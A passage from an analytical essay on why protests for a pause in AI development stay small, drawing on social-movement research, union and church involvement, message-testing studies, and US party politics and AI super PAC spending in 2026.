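Theusch already has the personal stake that the pause campaign is supposed to lack, but his account is missing Gamson's other ingredients. Nobody in it decides to buy the trucks, and there is no "we" that could object. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, used a similar image of a ball that keeps rolling once someone has pushed it, and said the speed did not bother her. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people described AI as something that happens to them. In focus groups, people cared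 a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Marchers who carry signs reading "AI is not inevitable" are arguing against this fatalism, while those who quote the title of the 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, may be reinforcing it. Benford found that the more nuclear disarmament activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, the less they themselves felt able to do anything about it. They overcame this by talking about duty. The same approach suits the pause campaign, because a duty to march doesn't depend on how much one more marcher changes the odds.

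Researchers disagree about how much associations with science fiction hurt the cause. Trippenbach and colleagues think that films help audiences imagine a loss of control but leave them associating it with superhero villains. In the Engagious groups, participants who heard the script that admitted its resemblance to science fiction brought up *2001*, *I, Robot* and *Terminator* on their own, and the researchers thought the films had given them a familiar reference point. Both can be right, because a film on its own makes the danger look invented, but alongside a real break-in it helps people understand what they have just heard. Chris, the London marcher who made the comparison, may have done his cause no harm, provided that he went on to mention the break-in.

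### What message tests have measured

Most researchers who have tested ways of telling people about AI risk have measured what people believe afterwards. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran the largest tests, three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. They also asked participants about supporting and signing a petition for responsible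 AI development, but the results in the main article cover only beliefs.

Smaller studies have found anything from almost no change in people's views to a large one. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a study in which AI Impacts, a research group, showed people written arguments and asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary that needs some caution, reports that estimates rose by an average of 1.3% among about 570 people when the arguments came without rebuttals. With rebuttals, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants said that one three-minute article had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56%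 said it had made them moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

The biggest shift came at a public talk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk, if development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and that 96% of those who answered afterwards thought the risk should be a global priority. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk, and whose median estimate is already 50%, are not typical of the public. An hour with other worried people may also persuade better than five headlines, which would fit the finding that people become activists through contact with other activists.

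Trippenbach and colleagues came closest to asking about action. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. They wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

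This kind of result doesn't prove that talk of extinction fails, though campaigners often take it as proof. Choosing between messages ranks them but doesn't show whether even the best would move anyone to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so one clumsy sentence could drag down its score. Mental health scored much lower because of a single line about a therapist chatbot that made its user doubt reality, and the existential messages might have suffered in the same way. The same research team also heard in its focus groups that people seldom connect their worry about jobs, the winning theme, with political action.

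None of these tests measured turnout. The Dutch petition study found that nearly a third of people willing to sign never did, so even sincere promises to act overstate how many people will act.

PauseAI UK could run a better test with the addresses it gained in September. Suppose it split 20,000 sign-ups at random into two halves before its next march. It could send one half an invitation that blames the executives and asks them for a pledge, and the other an invitation that blames the race and asks for a treaty. If 1.5% of one half came and 2% of the other, that would be 150 people against 200. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

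√(0.015 × 0.985 ÷ 10,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0019, or 0.19 percentage points

The half-point gap would be about 2.7 times that, too large to attribute to chance, provided organizers asked people at the march which email they had received and most answered.

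## The view that no unions, churches or other groups bring their members

Large movements usually grow by winning over groups that already exist, and almost no group with a mass membership has brought its members to a march for an AI pause. Many sociologists would look to this first to explain the small crowds. A priest or a union steward invites people who see each other every week. If PauseAI UK ran the email test, it would be inviting 20,000 people who mostly don't know one another, and at the assumed rates about 350 of them would come.

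Anthony Oberschall argued in 1973 that movements grow quickly when they recruit blocs of people who are already organized, and slowly when they recruit isolated individuals. Sociologists call the first method bloc recruitment, and the unions, churches and clubs that make it possible mobilizing structures. Sympathizers in a bloc are more likely to march because they hear the same announcement, know who else is going and share a bus. At the Dutch peace movement's rate of one marcher for every eighteen sympathizers, a union branch with 2,000 sympathetic members would send about 110 people, and three such branches would have doubled the London march of February 2026.

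### What the churches and colleges did in 1960

On 1 February 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. Within two months, students had held sit-ins in dozens of Southern cities. The sociologist Aldon Morris showed in 1981 that these protests had a lot of organization behind them, although the popular account is that they spread by themselves. Activists had already held sit-ins in at least fifteen cities between 1957 and 1960, often with help from a church or a youth council of the NAACP, the country's largest civil rights organization. The Greensboro students had belonged to such a council. After they acted, Douglas Moore, a minister in Durham, telephoned James Lawson, who had been training students in nonviolent protest at a church in Nashville. Less than two weeks later, more than a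 hundred Nashville students were sitting at lunch counters.

In 1982 Doug McAdam built a general theory of movements on this history. He argued that a movement needs "indigenous" organization, meaning institutions that the aggrieved people already run. For Black Southerners these were churches, colleges and NAACP chapters. These institutions supplied members, leaders, a way to spread news, and what he called solidary incentives, the respect and companionship that people get from a group and would lose by letting it down.

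In the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and 1956, for example, ministers announced the boycott from the pulpit, and congregations met in churches, took collections and bought station wagons to carry people to work. McAdam argues that the ministers didn't have to invent a reward for taking part, because they could make the boycott part of what a good church member did. This did much to solve Olson's free-rider problem, since anyone who rode the bus would have to face the congregation on Sunday.

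Later research supports only part of Morris's account. In a 2006 study of more than 300 Southern cities, Kenneth Andrews and Michael Biggs found that civil rights organizations helped bring about sit-ins, but that a core of committed activists mattered more than a large membership. They also found that news coverage clearly spread the protests from city to city, but saw little sign that personal networks did. A small group can therefore stage a sit-in with a few dozen determined people, but a march of many thousands also needs a large membership.

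The Dutch peace movement also had institutional support. Churches had founded its leading organization, the Interchurch Peace Council, which had hundreds of local groups. Its turnout rate therefore indicates what a campaign can achieve with help from parishes. The American march against abortion similarly relies on Catholic parishes and schools that charter buses every January.

### Unions

American union leaders describe AI in terms that pause campaigners could use. Liz Shuler is president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million workers. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that in April she called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous". Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports that twelve days later she called AI the biggest threat to working people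 in her lifetime. A march that drew one in a thousand of those workers would have nearly 15,000 people.

Shuler's demands concern how employers use AI. The federation's principles, published in October 2025 as AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describe a future in which technology makes work safer and comes with good union jobs. They would give workers a say in research and development and let unions negotiate protections with employers. All of this assumes that companies will keep building AI. Shuler is also careful about the federation's image. At the National Press Club she insisted that workers are "anti-greed" and not anti-technology (National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*), a position that is harder to maintain at a march to stop the training of new models.

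Other union leaders have similarly specific goals. Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters, which represents truck drivers, wants the federal government to require a safety driver in every robotaxi. Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers is pressing for a 32-hour week. A safety-driver rule would protect members no matter how capable the software became, so a union that won it would have less reason to care about a pause.

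Unions can get people to protest over AI when a contract is at stake. In October 2026, Yale's clerical and technical workers held their largest rally since 1983. After 14 months of negotiations, they wanted limits on the university's AI tools and benefits that keep up with inflation. According to Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026), the unions accuse Yale of introducing a $150 million AI system without the 90 days' notice their agreement requires. The marchers were pressing one employer over an agreement it had signed, and they had a deadline in January. A library assistant whose tasks the software now does has little reason to protest for a treaty with China instead.

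Actors and writers have taken the same approach with more success. Both went on strike against the Hollywood studios in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Video game performers ended a strike in 2025 after winning rules on consent and disclosure for digital copies of their voices and movements. In Britain, members of the actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in December 2025 to refuse digital scanning on set, in a ballot meant to show producers that they would act. Britain's union federation, the Trades Union Congress, has asked for laws that give workers a say over AI at work. Actors can hurt a studio by refusing to work for it, but they can't put the same pressure on Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

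Some unions also have ties to the technology. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million training academy with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew finding that one in five American workers used AI in their jobs, and describes a split between unions that want the jobs from building data centers and members who want the building stopped. National Nurses United, the flight attendants' union and the American Association of University Professors back a moratorium on new data centers, but AI training could continue in the existing ones.

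Several labor organizations have endorsed a demand very close to the marchers'. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, one of which would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed it, alongside PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute, in turn, joined a letter to Congress about workers' rights after the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and other groups had organized and sent it (Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026)).

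These signatures suggest that union leaders don't object to the demand itself. A leader can quickly endorse 33 principles without asking members for anything, while a march would take money and staff time and might test members' patience. Any of these unions could still do more without waiting for the whole federation. The AFL-CIO's leadership declined to endorse the 1963 March on Washington, but the United Auto Workers helped pay for it and brought thousands of members.

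### Churches

Pope Leo XIV has given AI more prominence than any other religious leader. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity and labor. But in his message for World Communications Day, published in January 2026, he wrote that the task was to guide digital innovation, not to stop it. The Vatican has also worked with the industry for years, and Microsoft and IBM signed the Vatican's statement on AI ethics in 2020. Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but a friar's signature doesn't get parishes to tell their members about the call.

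American evangelical leaders have come closer to the protesters' position. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump on behalf of a group of evangelical leaders, warning against autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. But they also said they didn't want the AI revolution to slow down. In practice they were asking for a ban on the most dangerous kind of system and faster progress on the rest, whereas a pause would probably halt both for a while.

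Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association signed the 2026 declaration as organizations. Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed as an individual, and the association, which represents dozens of denominations, is not on the list. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* stresses how unusual it is to find these groups beside progressive campaigners. Pastors may be wary of joining those campaigners. Most white evangelicals voted for Trump, who opposes a slowdown, so a pastor who organized a bus to a march against Trump's policy would risk a quarrel within the congregation, which seldom happens with buses to the anti-abortion march.

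Churches are also slow to treat a new subject as a moral duty. Catholics have heard about abortion from the pulpit for decades, but few congregations have probably heard a sermon on superintelligence. If Leo XIV's interest in AI reaches the parishes, churches could take up the subject sooner, even without any work by campaigners.

### Parents, students and environmental groups

Parents have organized quickly and asked for pauses of their own. In November 2026 an alliance of parents' groups held rallies in New York and six other cities against Google's AI tools in schools. One coalition in New York wants a two-year halt to generative AI in the city's public schools, to leave time for research (Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026)). The city had already imposed a one-year moratorium for many younger pupils. Just over a week before the rallies, Google had said it would switch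 the tools off by default and let school administrators turn them on.

Parents can therefore already ask for a pause that a school board can grant, and they can check the results on their own child's tablet. Kelly Clancy, one of the New York organizers, logged in to her children's school accounts to see what they could still reach. Some of the most active parents also support the larger demand. Parents RISE! signed the declaration, and so did Megan Garcia, whose lawsuit against Character.AI had asked for much less.

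Of all groups, students have most clearly asked for what the pause campaign wants. On 20 October they joined a walkout on campuses across the country, called by a new coalition, Irreplaceable, to demand a freeze on AI development. Campuses still have several of the advantages they had in 1960, because students live close together, belong to clubs and have freer weekdays than most adults. But many students use AI for their coursework, and some hope to build it. Genevieve Morrison, who organized the walkout at the Colorado School of Mines, complained that classmates used AI on tests "with impunity". She also said that students who had spent four years learning to code were entering a job market where employers didn't want them.

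Local organizers brought their own concerns to the walkout, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*, Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) and Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*.

| Place | Who organized or spoke | What they talked about |
|---|---|---|
| Tallahassee | Florida A&M students in Dream Defenders, a racial justice group | Surveillance of their communities, and AI that rejects job applicants |
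| Boston | College students and the head of the state teachers' union | Jobs, privacy and safety; teachers in place of classroom software |
| Golden, Colorado | Engineering students | Cheating, climate and jobs for programmers |
| Denver | A local organizer, outside the utilities regulator | A statewide moratorium and limits on data centers |

Existing groups bring their own causes when they join a campaign, so a variety of causes is to be expected. That variety may be unavoidable if these groups take part, and it makes the turnout a poor measure of support for a pause on training.

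Environmental organizations have members and experience with marches. Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch were partners in the walkout, and in December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centers. They object to the centers' water use, power plants and emissions, so they would still object to a data center that ran only today's models. Transformer reports that the organizers of the February march in London cited the support of Global Action Plan, an environmental charity that had coordinated demonstrations against data centers on the same weekend. Those demonstrations may well have drawn people away from the march.

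### Professional bodies and the AI-safety community

Doctors, engineers and academics might seem likely to support a pause, because their associations exist partly to set standards before something goes wrong. Pi and colleagues found that professional associations, unions and employee groups often oppose an AI system before it has harmed anyone, to defend the norms of their work, so the lack of victims should matter less to them.

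These groups have members who use AI or build it. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and in its 2024 survey two-thirds of physicians said they used AI in their work. An association that called for a halt would have to explain to many of its members why a tool they like shouldn't improve. Some professionals are more willing to act alone. When Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, they published supporting statements from employees of AI companies and outside experts (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). An endorsement from an OpenAI researcher makes news, but it doesn't bring a group's members to a march.

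Some groups distrust the AI safety community, which the pause campaign came from. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argues that AI safety has drawn attention away from harms that people, above all Black people, already suffer. The evidence is a computer-assisted review of 69,290 conference papers. Of the 2,182 classed as safety research, eight mentioned race, and only 11% mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The paper also cites an interview in which Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that other issues would not matter once everyone was extinct. A group that campaigns against police surveillance could easily take that as a dismissal of its work.

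The review measures what researchers put in titles and abstracts, so it is weak evidence about the people at a pause march and can't show that distrust has kept any organization away. The walkout is some evidence against that explanation. Dream Defenders and other racial justice groups supported a freeze that Stop the AI Race had also joined. A coalition with civil rights leaders among its founders had invited them, so the invitation may have mattered more than the demand.

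The pause campaign does have an existing community to recruit from, which McAdam calls indigenous organization. Early marchers came largely from the small community of people who discuss AI risk at meetups and on LessWrong. Even in that community, many who want a slowdown stay away from protests. In one online debate, a supporter of PauseAI admitted to feeling silly about it because street protest had much lower status than research and long policy reports. Others thought that demanding a pause would use up influence they needed with companies and regulators. Civil rights ministers could make marching respectable in their congregations, but the pause campaign has few people who can do that for AI researchers, many of whom work for the companies the marchers oppose.

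### "No Kings" and the Freeze AI walkout

The "No Kings" protests against President Trump show how many people American organizations can now bring out. On 18 October 2025, organizers counted nearly seven million people at more than 2,700 events, while independent data journalists estimated about five million. More than 200 national organizations supported the protests. The leaders included Indivisible, a network of local political groups, and MoveOn, which has a very large email list. Civil liberties, environmental and veterans' groups also helped, as did unions including the American Federation of Teachers, the Service Employees International Union and National Nurses United.

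On the lower estimate, the "No Kings" events drew about 1,850 people each on average (5,000,000 ÷ 2,700). If about 55% of America's 265 million adults disapproved of Trump, one in 29 of them marched. That is lower than the Dutch rate but of the same order of magnitude, forty years later and in a much larger country. On a cautious reading of the polls, about 400,000 Bay Area adults would support a pause. At the "No Kings" rate, nearly 14,000 of them would have marched in July 2026, but at most about 400 people did.

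The Freeze AI walkout came a year later and also had well-known partners. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18, including National Nurses United, Public Citizen and Women's March, and the list later grew to 22. National Nurses United and Public Citizen had both helped lead "No Kings". The nurses' California affiliate is based in Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco, and represents roughly 100,000 nurses. One percent of them would have made a crowd of about 1,000, but KQED found about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office.

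Listing a group as a partner on a web page therefore doesn't guarantee that its members will come. The walkout took place on a Tuesday, and many American union contracts forbid strikes while they are in force, so nurses who left a shift to join it could have faced discipline. Irreplaceable was also only two months old. A Saturday march for which the union chartered buses and asked its stewards to recruit would be a fairer test of whether a union can bring its members.

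Another possible explanation for the difference in turnout is that organizations can fill streets only when their members already care about the issue. Far more Americans name the government or poor leadership as the country's top problem than name technology of any kind, so a union would find it easier to bring members to a protest against Trump than to one against superintelligence. The "No Kings" protests had both strong organizations and strong public feeling, so their turnout can't be used to separate the effects of the two.

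### Crowds without old organizations

Some very large protests have started with little help from established groups. In May 2011 an online network called Democracia Real Ya drew tens of thousands of Spaniards to protests against austerity without the big unions and parties. Eva Anduiza and her colleagues found that the groups behind this protest were newer than those behind other Spanish demonstrations, and that most had no formal members. In France, the yellow vest protests against a fuel tax grew from an online petition and Facebook groups. The interior ministry counted more than 280,000 people on the first day, 17 November 2018, many of them at roundabouts near their homes.

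These cases show that a mass protest doesn't always need churches or unions behind it. They fit a weaker claim fairly well, that a mass protest needs either existing groups or a grievance so widely felt that strangers will act on a message from other strangers. French drivers noticed the price of fuel every week. PauseAI UK had a similar online surge of sign-ups in September, but it produced few marchers. The Women's March of January 2017 falls somewhere in between. It began with Facebook posts and drew several million people, but by then hundreds of organizations had joined, including Planned Parenthood, and they provided much of the support that the posts could not.

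In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that online tools let people assemble a huge crowd without the months of joint work that a march used to require, so they miss the practice in making decisions together. The organizers of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange buses, food and sound equipment, and through that work they learned to trust one another and plan the next step. Protesters at Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013, whom Tufekci observed in person, filled the park within days but struggled to agree on who could speak for them when the government offered talks. She called the result a tactical freeze, in which a movement keeps repeating its first tactic because it has no accepted way to choose another.

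The yellow vests had the same trouble. The French prime minister invited eight of them to a meeting, but only two came, and one left almost at once. They still won the cancellation of the fuel tax and a package of about €10 billion, which President Macron could grant without negotiating with the protesters. A pause would take years of talks between governments, and campaigners would have to bring people back each time the talks stalled. A union or a church can do that because its members keep meeting between marches.

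## The view that neither party has taken up the demand

Political parties keep people organized between marches. They have volunteers, mailing lists, officeholders who can speak at rallies, and the loyalty of many voters. On this view, protests for an AI pause stay small because neither major American party has used these resources to support the demand. People who want AI slowed hear little about a pause from the politicians they vote for, their party doesn't invite them to march, and they have little reason to think anyone in power would respond.

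### When people expect protest to work

Sociologists use "political opportunity" to mean the features of a political system that make protest look more or less worthwhile. In *Power in Movement* (1998), the political scientist Sidney Tarrow names four changes that encourage people to press their demands: institutions become more open to them, leaders fall out, allies become available, or the state becomes less able to repress protest. He adds that threats also move people to act, and that opportunities lead to protest when people think doing nothing will leave them much worse off.

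Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, credits the first explicit use of the idea to Peter Eisinger, who wanted to know why people protested more in some American cities than in others. In *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (1972), Eisinger called a city open if different groups could win representation and officials responded to them, and closed if a few people held power and ignored everyone else. He thought protest might peak in partly open cities, even though people in closed ones have no other way to be heard. In a closed city protest looks futile or dangerous, and in a very open one people can get what they want by asking. In a partly open city, people have seen enough change to believe that more is possible, and they lose patience when it comes slowly.

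Eisinger and his assistants read six months of local newspapers from 1968 for 43 cities and found 120 protests against local government. He excluded riots, although Meyer's review describes them as his subject. The results fit the idea that protest peaks in partly open cities. Of the 17 cities with elected mayors, whom voters can punish, 65% had three or more protests, compared with 31% of the 26 cities run by appointed managers. Black residents protested more where their share of council seats was closer to their share of the population. But protest was also more common where few people had managerial or official jobs, which Eisinger took as a sign that a small group held the resources needed for power.

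The correlations are only about 0.3, so each factor accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation between cities. They also measure how often people protested, not how many came. Newspapers gave a size for 96 of the protests, which drew about 180 people on average, roughly as many as marched in San Francisco in March 2026. Pause campaigners already protest fairly often, but few people come each time.

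*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) applied the idea to whole countries by comparing the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. By Meyer's account, Kitschelt found that opponents worked through official channels where the state was open to them and turned to confrontation where it was closed. Americans who worry about AI can vote, sue or testify at a council meeting, so many may never feel the need to march.

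Of eleven later tests of the theory that Meyer tabulates, five support it, four count against it and two are mixed. One reason for the split is that researchers disagree about whether a hostile government discourages protest or provokes it. Meyer found that American campaigns against nuclear weapons reached the most people when government policy was especially belligerent and official routes to influence seemed closed. Visible protest was least likely when a president welcomed activists into the White House.

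This finding is a problem for the view that a pause needs allies in office. Meyer reconciles the studies by proposing that excluded groups need encouragement before they protest, while well-connected middle-class movements, such as the peace and environmental movements, protest when they lose their political access. The pause campaign looks more like the peace movement. Many of the people who worry most about superintelligence know someone at an AI company or in government, and some avoid marches to protect their influence. Losing those allies might lead them to protest.

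### What happened to the antiwar movement

The American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan is the clearest case of party loyalty first raising and then lowering turnout at protests. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas collected 5,398 surveys from demonstrators, interviewed the movement's leaders and observed its protests for *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011). They concluded that the movement shrank because Democrats, who had marched partly out of hostility to Republicans, stopped coming.

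The largest protest in their study, in January 2007, drew more than 100,000 people. By October 2009, nine months after Barack Obama became president, protests drew hundreds, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Econlib (2011) quotes. The share of demonstrators who called themselves Democrats fell from about half to roughly a fifth over the period. Both wars were still going on, and Obama was sending more troops to Afghanistan. According to Heaney and Rojas's later book, which ZNetwork quotes, people went home in response to "a party victory", not a policy victory.

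Going by Heaney and Rojas's own numbers, the loss of Democrats can't be the whole explanation, at least not directly. If half of the 100,000 people who marched in January 2007 were Democrats, about 50,000 were not. If 500 people came to a typical protest in October 2009 and a fifth were Democrats, only 400 were not. So more than 99% of the other demonstrators had stopped coming too. Heaney and Rojas, as quoted in Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*, answer that without Democrats the movement "could no longer achieve critical mass". When one group leaves, others can stop coming because they don't want to join a small crowd. Many of the independents probably disliked President Bush as much as the Democrats did, and had less reason to march once he had left office.

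The antiwar movement therefore drew marchers who came partly to oppose the other party. The same motive brought millions to the "No Kings" protests. The pause campaign can draw only on people who care about the issue itself.

### What the public thinks of the parties on AI

Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI and 21% trusted the Republicans, a difference smaller than the poll's margin of error. The largest group, 39%, trusted neither party. The Democrats had no clear lead even though 67% disapproved of how President Trump was dealing with AI and only 31% approved, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

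The two parties' supporters also share some views on AI. Majorities of both groups think it is developing too quickly, and similar shares of each want the government to keep it under human control and protect workers. They differ on what to weigh against those goals, with Republicans giving more importance to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats giving more to the environment.

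These figures fit the view that neither party represents people who want AI slowed, but they don't show that more people would march if one did. The poll asked which party would handle AI better, not which would slow it down, and someone who trusts neither party may distrust politicians in general. The poll also predates the last weeks of an election campaign in which Democrats attacked data centers almost everywhere, so more people may now favor the Democrats on AI.

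### Where politicians stand

On 29 September 2026 Trump, who thinks a slowdown would help China, promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The same day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. For a few weeks before the signing, the executives had called for a slower pace while the president refused one. Tarrow thinks this kind of split among leaders helps protesters. The accord let both sides appear together as people dealing with the problem.

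Other Republicans have gone further than Trump, but none in the table below has asked for a halt to training. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face break-in. Outside Congress, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

Support for a pause is strongest on the left of the Democratic Party. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, called for a moratorium on new data centers. Nine months later, he and Casar proposed their bill for a pause. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, but the party as a whole has not adopted the demand.

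| Politician | What they have asked for or done | Would it halt frontier training? |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (Republican) | No slowdown; a voluntary accord (September 2026) | No |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) | Inquiry into OpenAI (September 2026) | No |
| Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Bill on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks | No |
| Byron Donalds (Republican) | State regulation of AI (2026 campaign for governor of Florida) | No |
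| Greg Abbott (Republican) | An end to new data center permits in Texas (2026) | No |
| Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (September 2026) | Yes |
| Gina Hinojosa (Democrat) | A moratorium on new data centers in Texas (2026 campaign) | No |
| Valerie Foushee (Democrat) | Rules for chatbots; federal transparency and technical standards (November 2026) | No |
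| Jimmy Panetta (Democrat) | Federal law that preserves "American innovation and competitiveness" | No |

By Eisinger's reasoning, protest should be most common where the political system is neither fully open nor fully closed, so the United States in 2026 should have been a good place for pause protests. The White House refused the demand, a few members of Congress supported it, company heads publicly disagreed with the president, and nobody seriously repressed the marches. There were many protests, including one with rallies in about twenty cities on the same day, but the crowds stayed small. Britain has a different party system and also has a shortfall, with London's marches at least as large as San Francisco's, so the positions of American parties can be only part of the explanation.

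### The industry's money

Politicians might avoid the subject partly because they fear the AI industry's political spending. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors including Marc Andreessen. It wants light federal regulation. A rival network called Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

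NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races undecided at the time. Its higher win rate is weak evidence of influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge analyzed federal records and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

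The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June, in which Alex Bores, who had written the state's law on frontier AI, was running for Congress. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Sledge gives a combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent in the primaries. Bores lost, even though on NDTV Profit's figures the network supporting him outspent the one opposing him by almost two to one. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) nonetheless describes him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers". The spending may still have frightened other politicians. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of the technology industry, argued that Leading the Future meant to intimidate lawmakers out of acting on AI safety at all, according to Daily Caller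 News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Neither network offered anything to a candidate who wanted a pause. Leading the Future would have opposed such a candidate, and the better-known donors to Public First work at a company that trains frontier models. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI. A politician who called for a pause could therefore expect wealthy opponents and no equally wealthy supporters.

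That calculation may be changing. Leading the Future made its biggest bet of the general election on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network reportedly spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her race, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Brockman had already withdrawn a planned $25 million donation after his employees objected. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's spending.

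### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They also took at least five governorships from Republicans, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). The article also reports that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor want tighter rules on data centers and 12 support bans or moratoria. Voters approved nearly all the local measures to restrict data centers.

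The Democrats probably gained something from opposing data centers, but it is unclear from the results how much. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis which found that the lawmakers who most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. Many were presumably Republicans, who were losing everywhere. Texas governor Abbott and attorney general Ken Paxton turned against data centers late in the campaign and still lost. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin quote the head of a technology industry group who called the vote "a referendum on Trump and his economy".

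None of the news reports on the results describes a winner who campaigned for a pause in frontier AI. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who won House seats, wrote two of the country's broadest state AI laws, but those laws regulate AI without halting its development. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia came closer to the marchers' language in his victory speech, where he accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause extinction. He used the danger to attack the billionaires, and NDTV Profit reports no demand that they stop training. Casar comes closest to an exception because he had sponsored the bill two months earlier. After the election, he called for the new majority to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" and described the results as the beginning of a much larger upheaval over AI.

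The new Democratic majority's plans also stop well short of a pause. Senator Ed Markey promised the industry many subpoenas. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* cites reports that Democrats will probably begin with investigations and that sweeping federal regulation is unlikely soon. Trump can veto any bill they pass.

Researchers would disagree about how this should affect turnout. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003), in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, found evidence that divided government created opportunities for Black protest, and from January 2027 the United States will have a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. On that evidence, pause campaigners might expect larger crowds. Heaney and Rojas's work suggests smaller ones, because people who were marching partly against Republicans may feel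 that they have won. The San Francisco march eleven days after the election was slightly smaller than the one in March, but it came too soon after the election, and the difference was too small, to support either prediction.

### What a partisan home would cost

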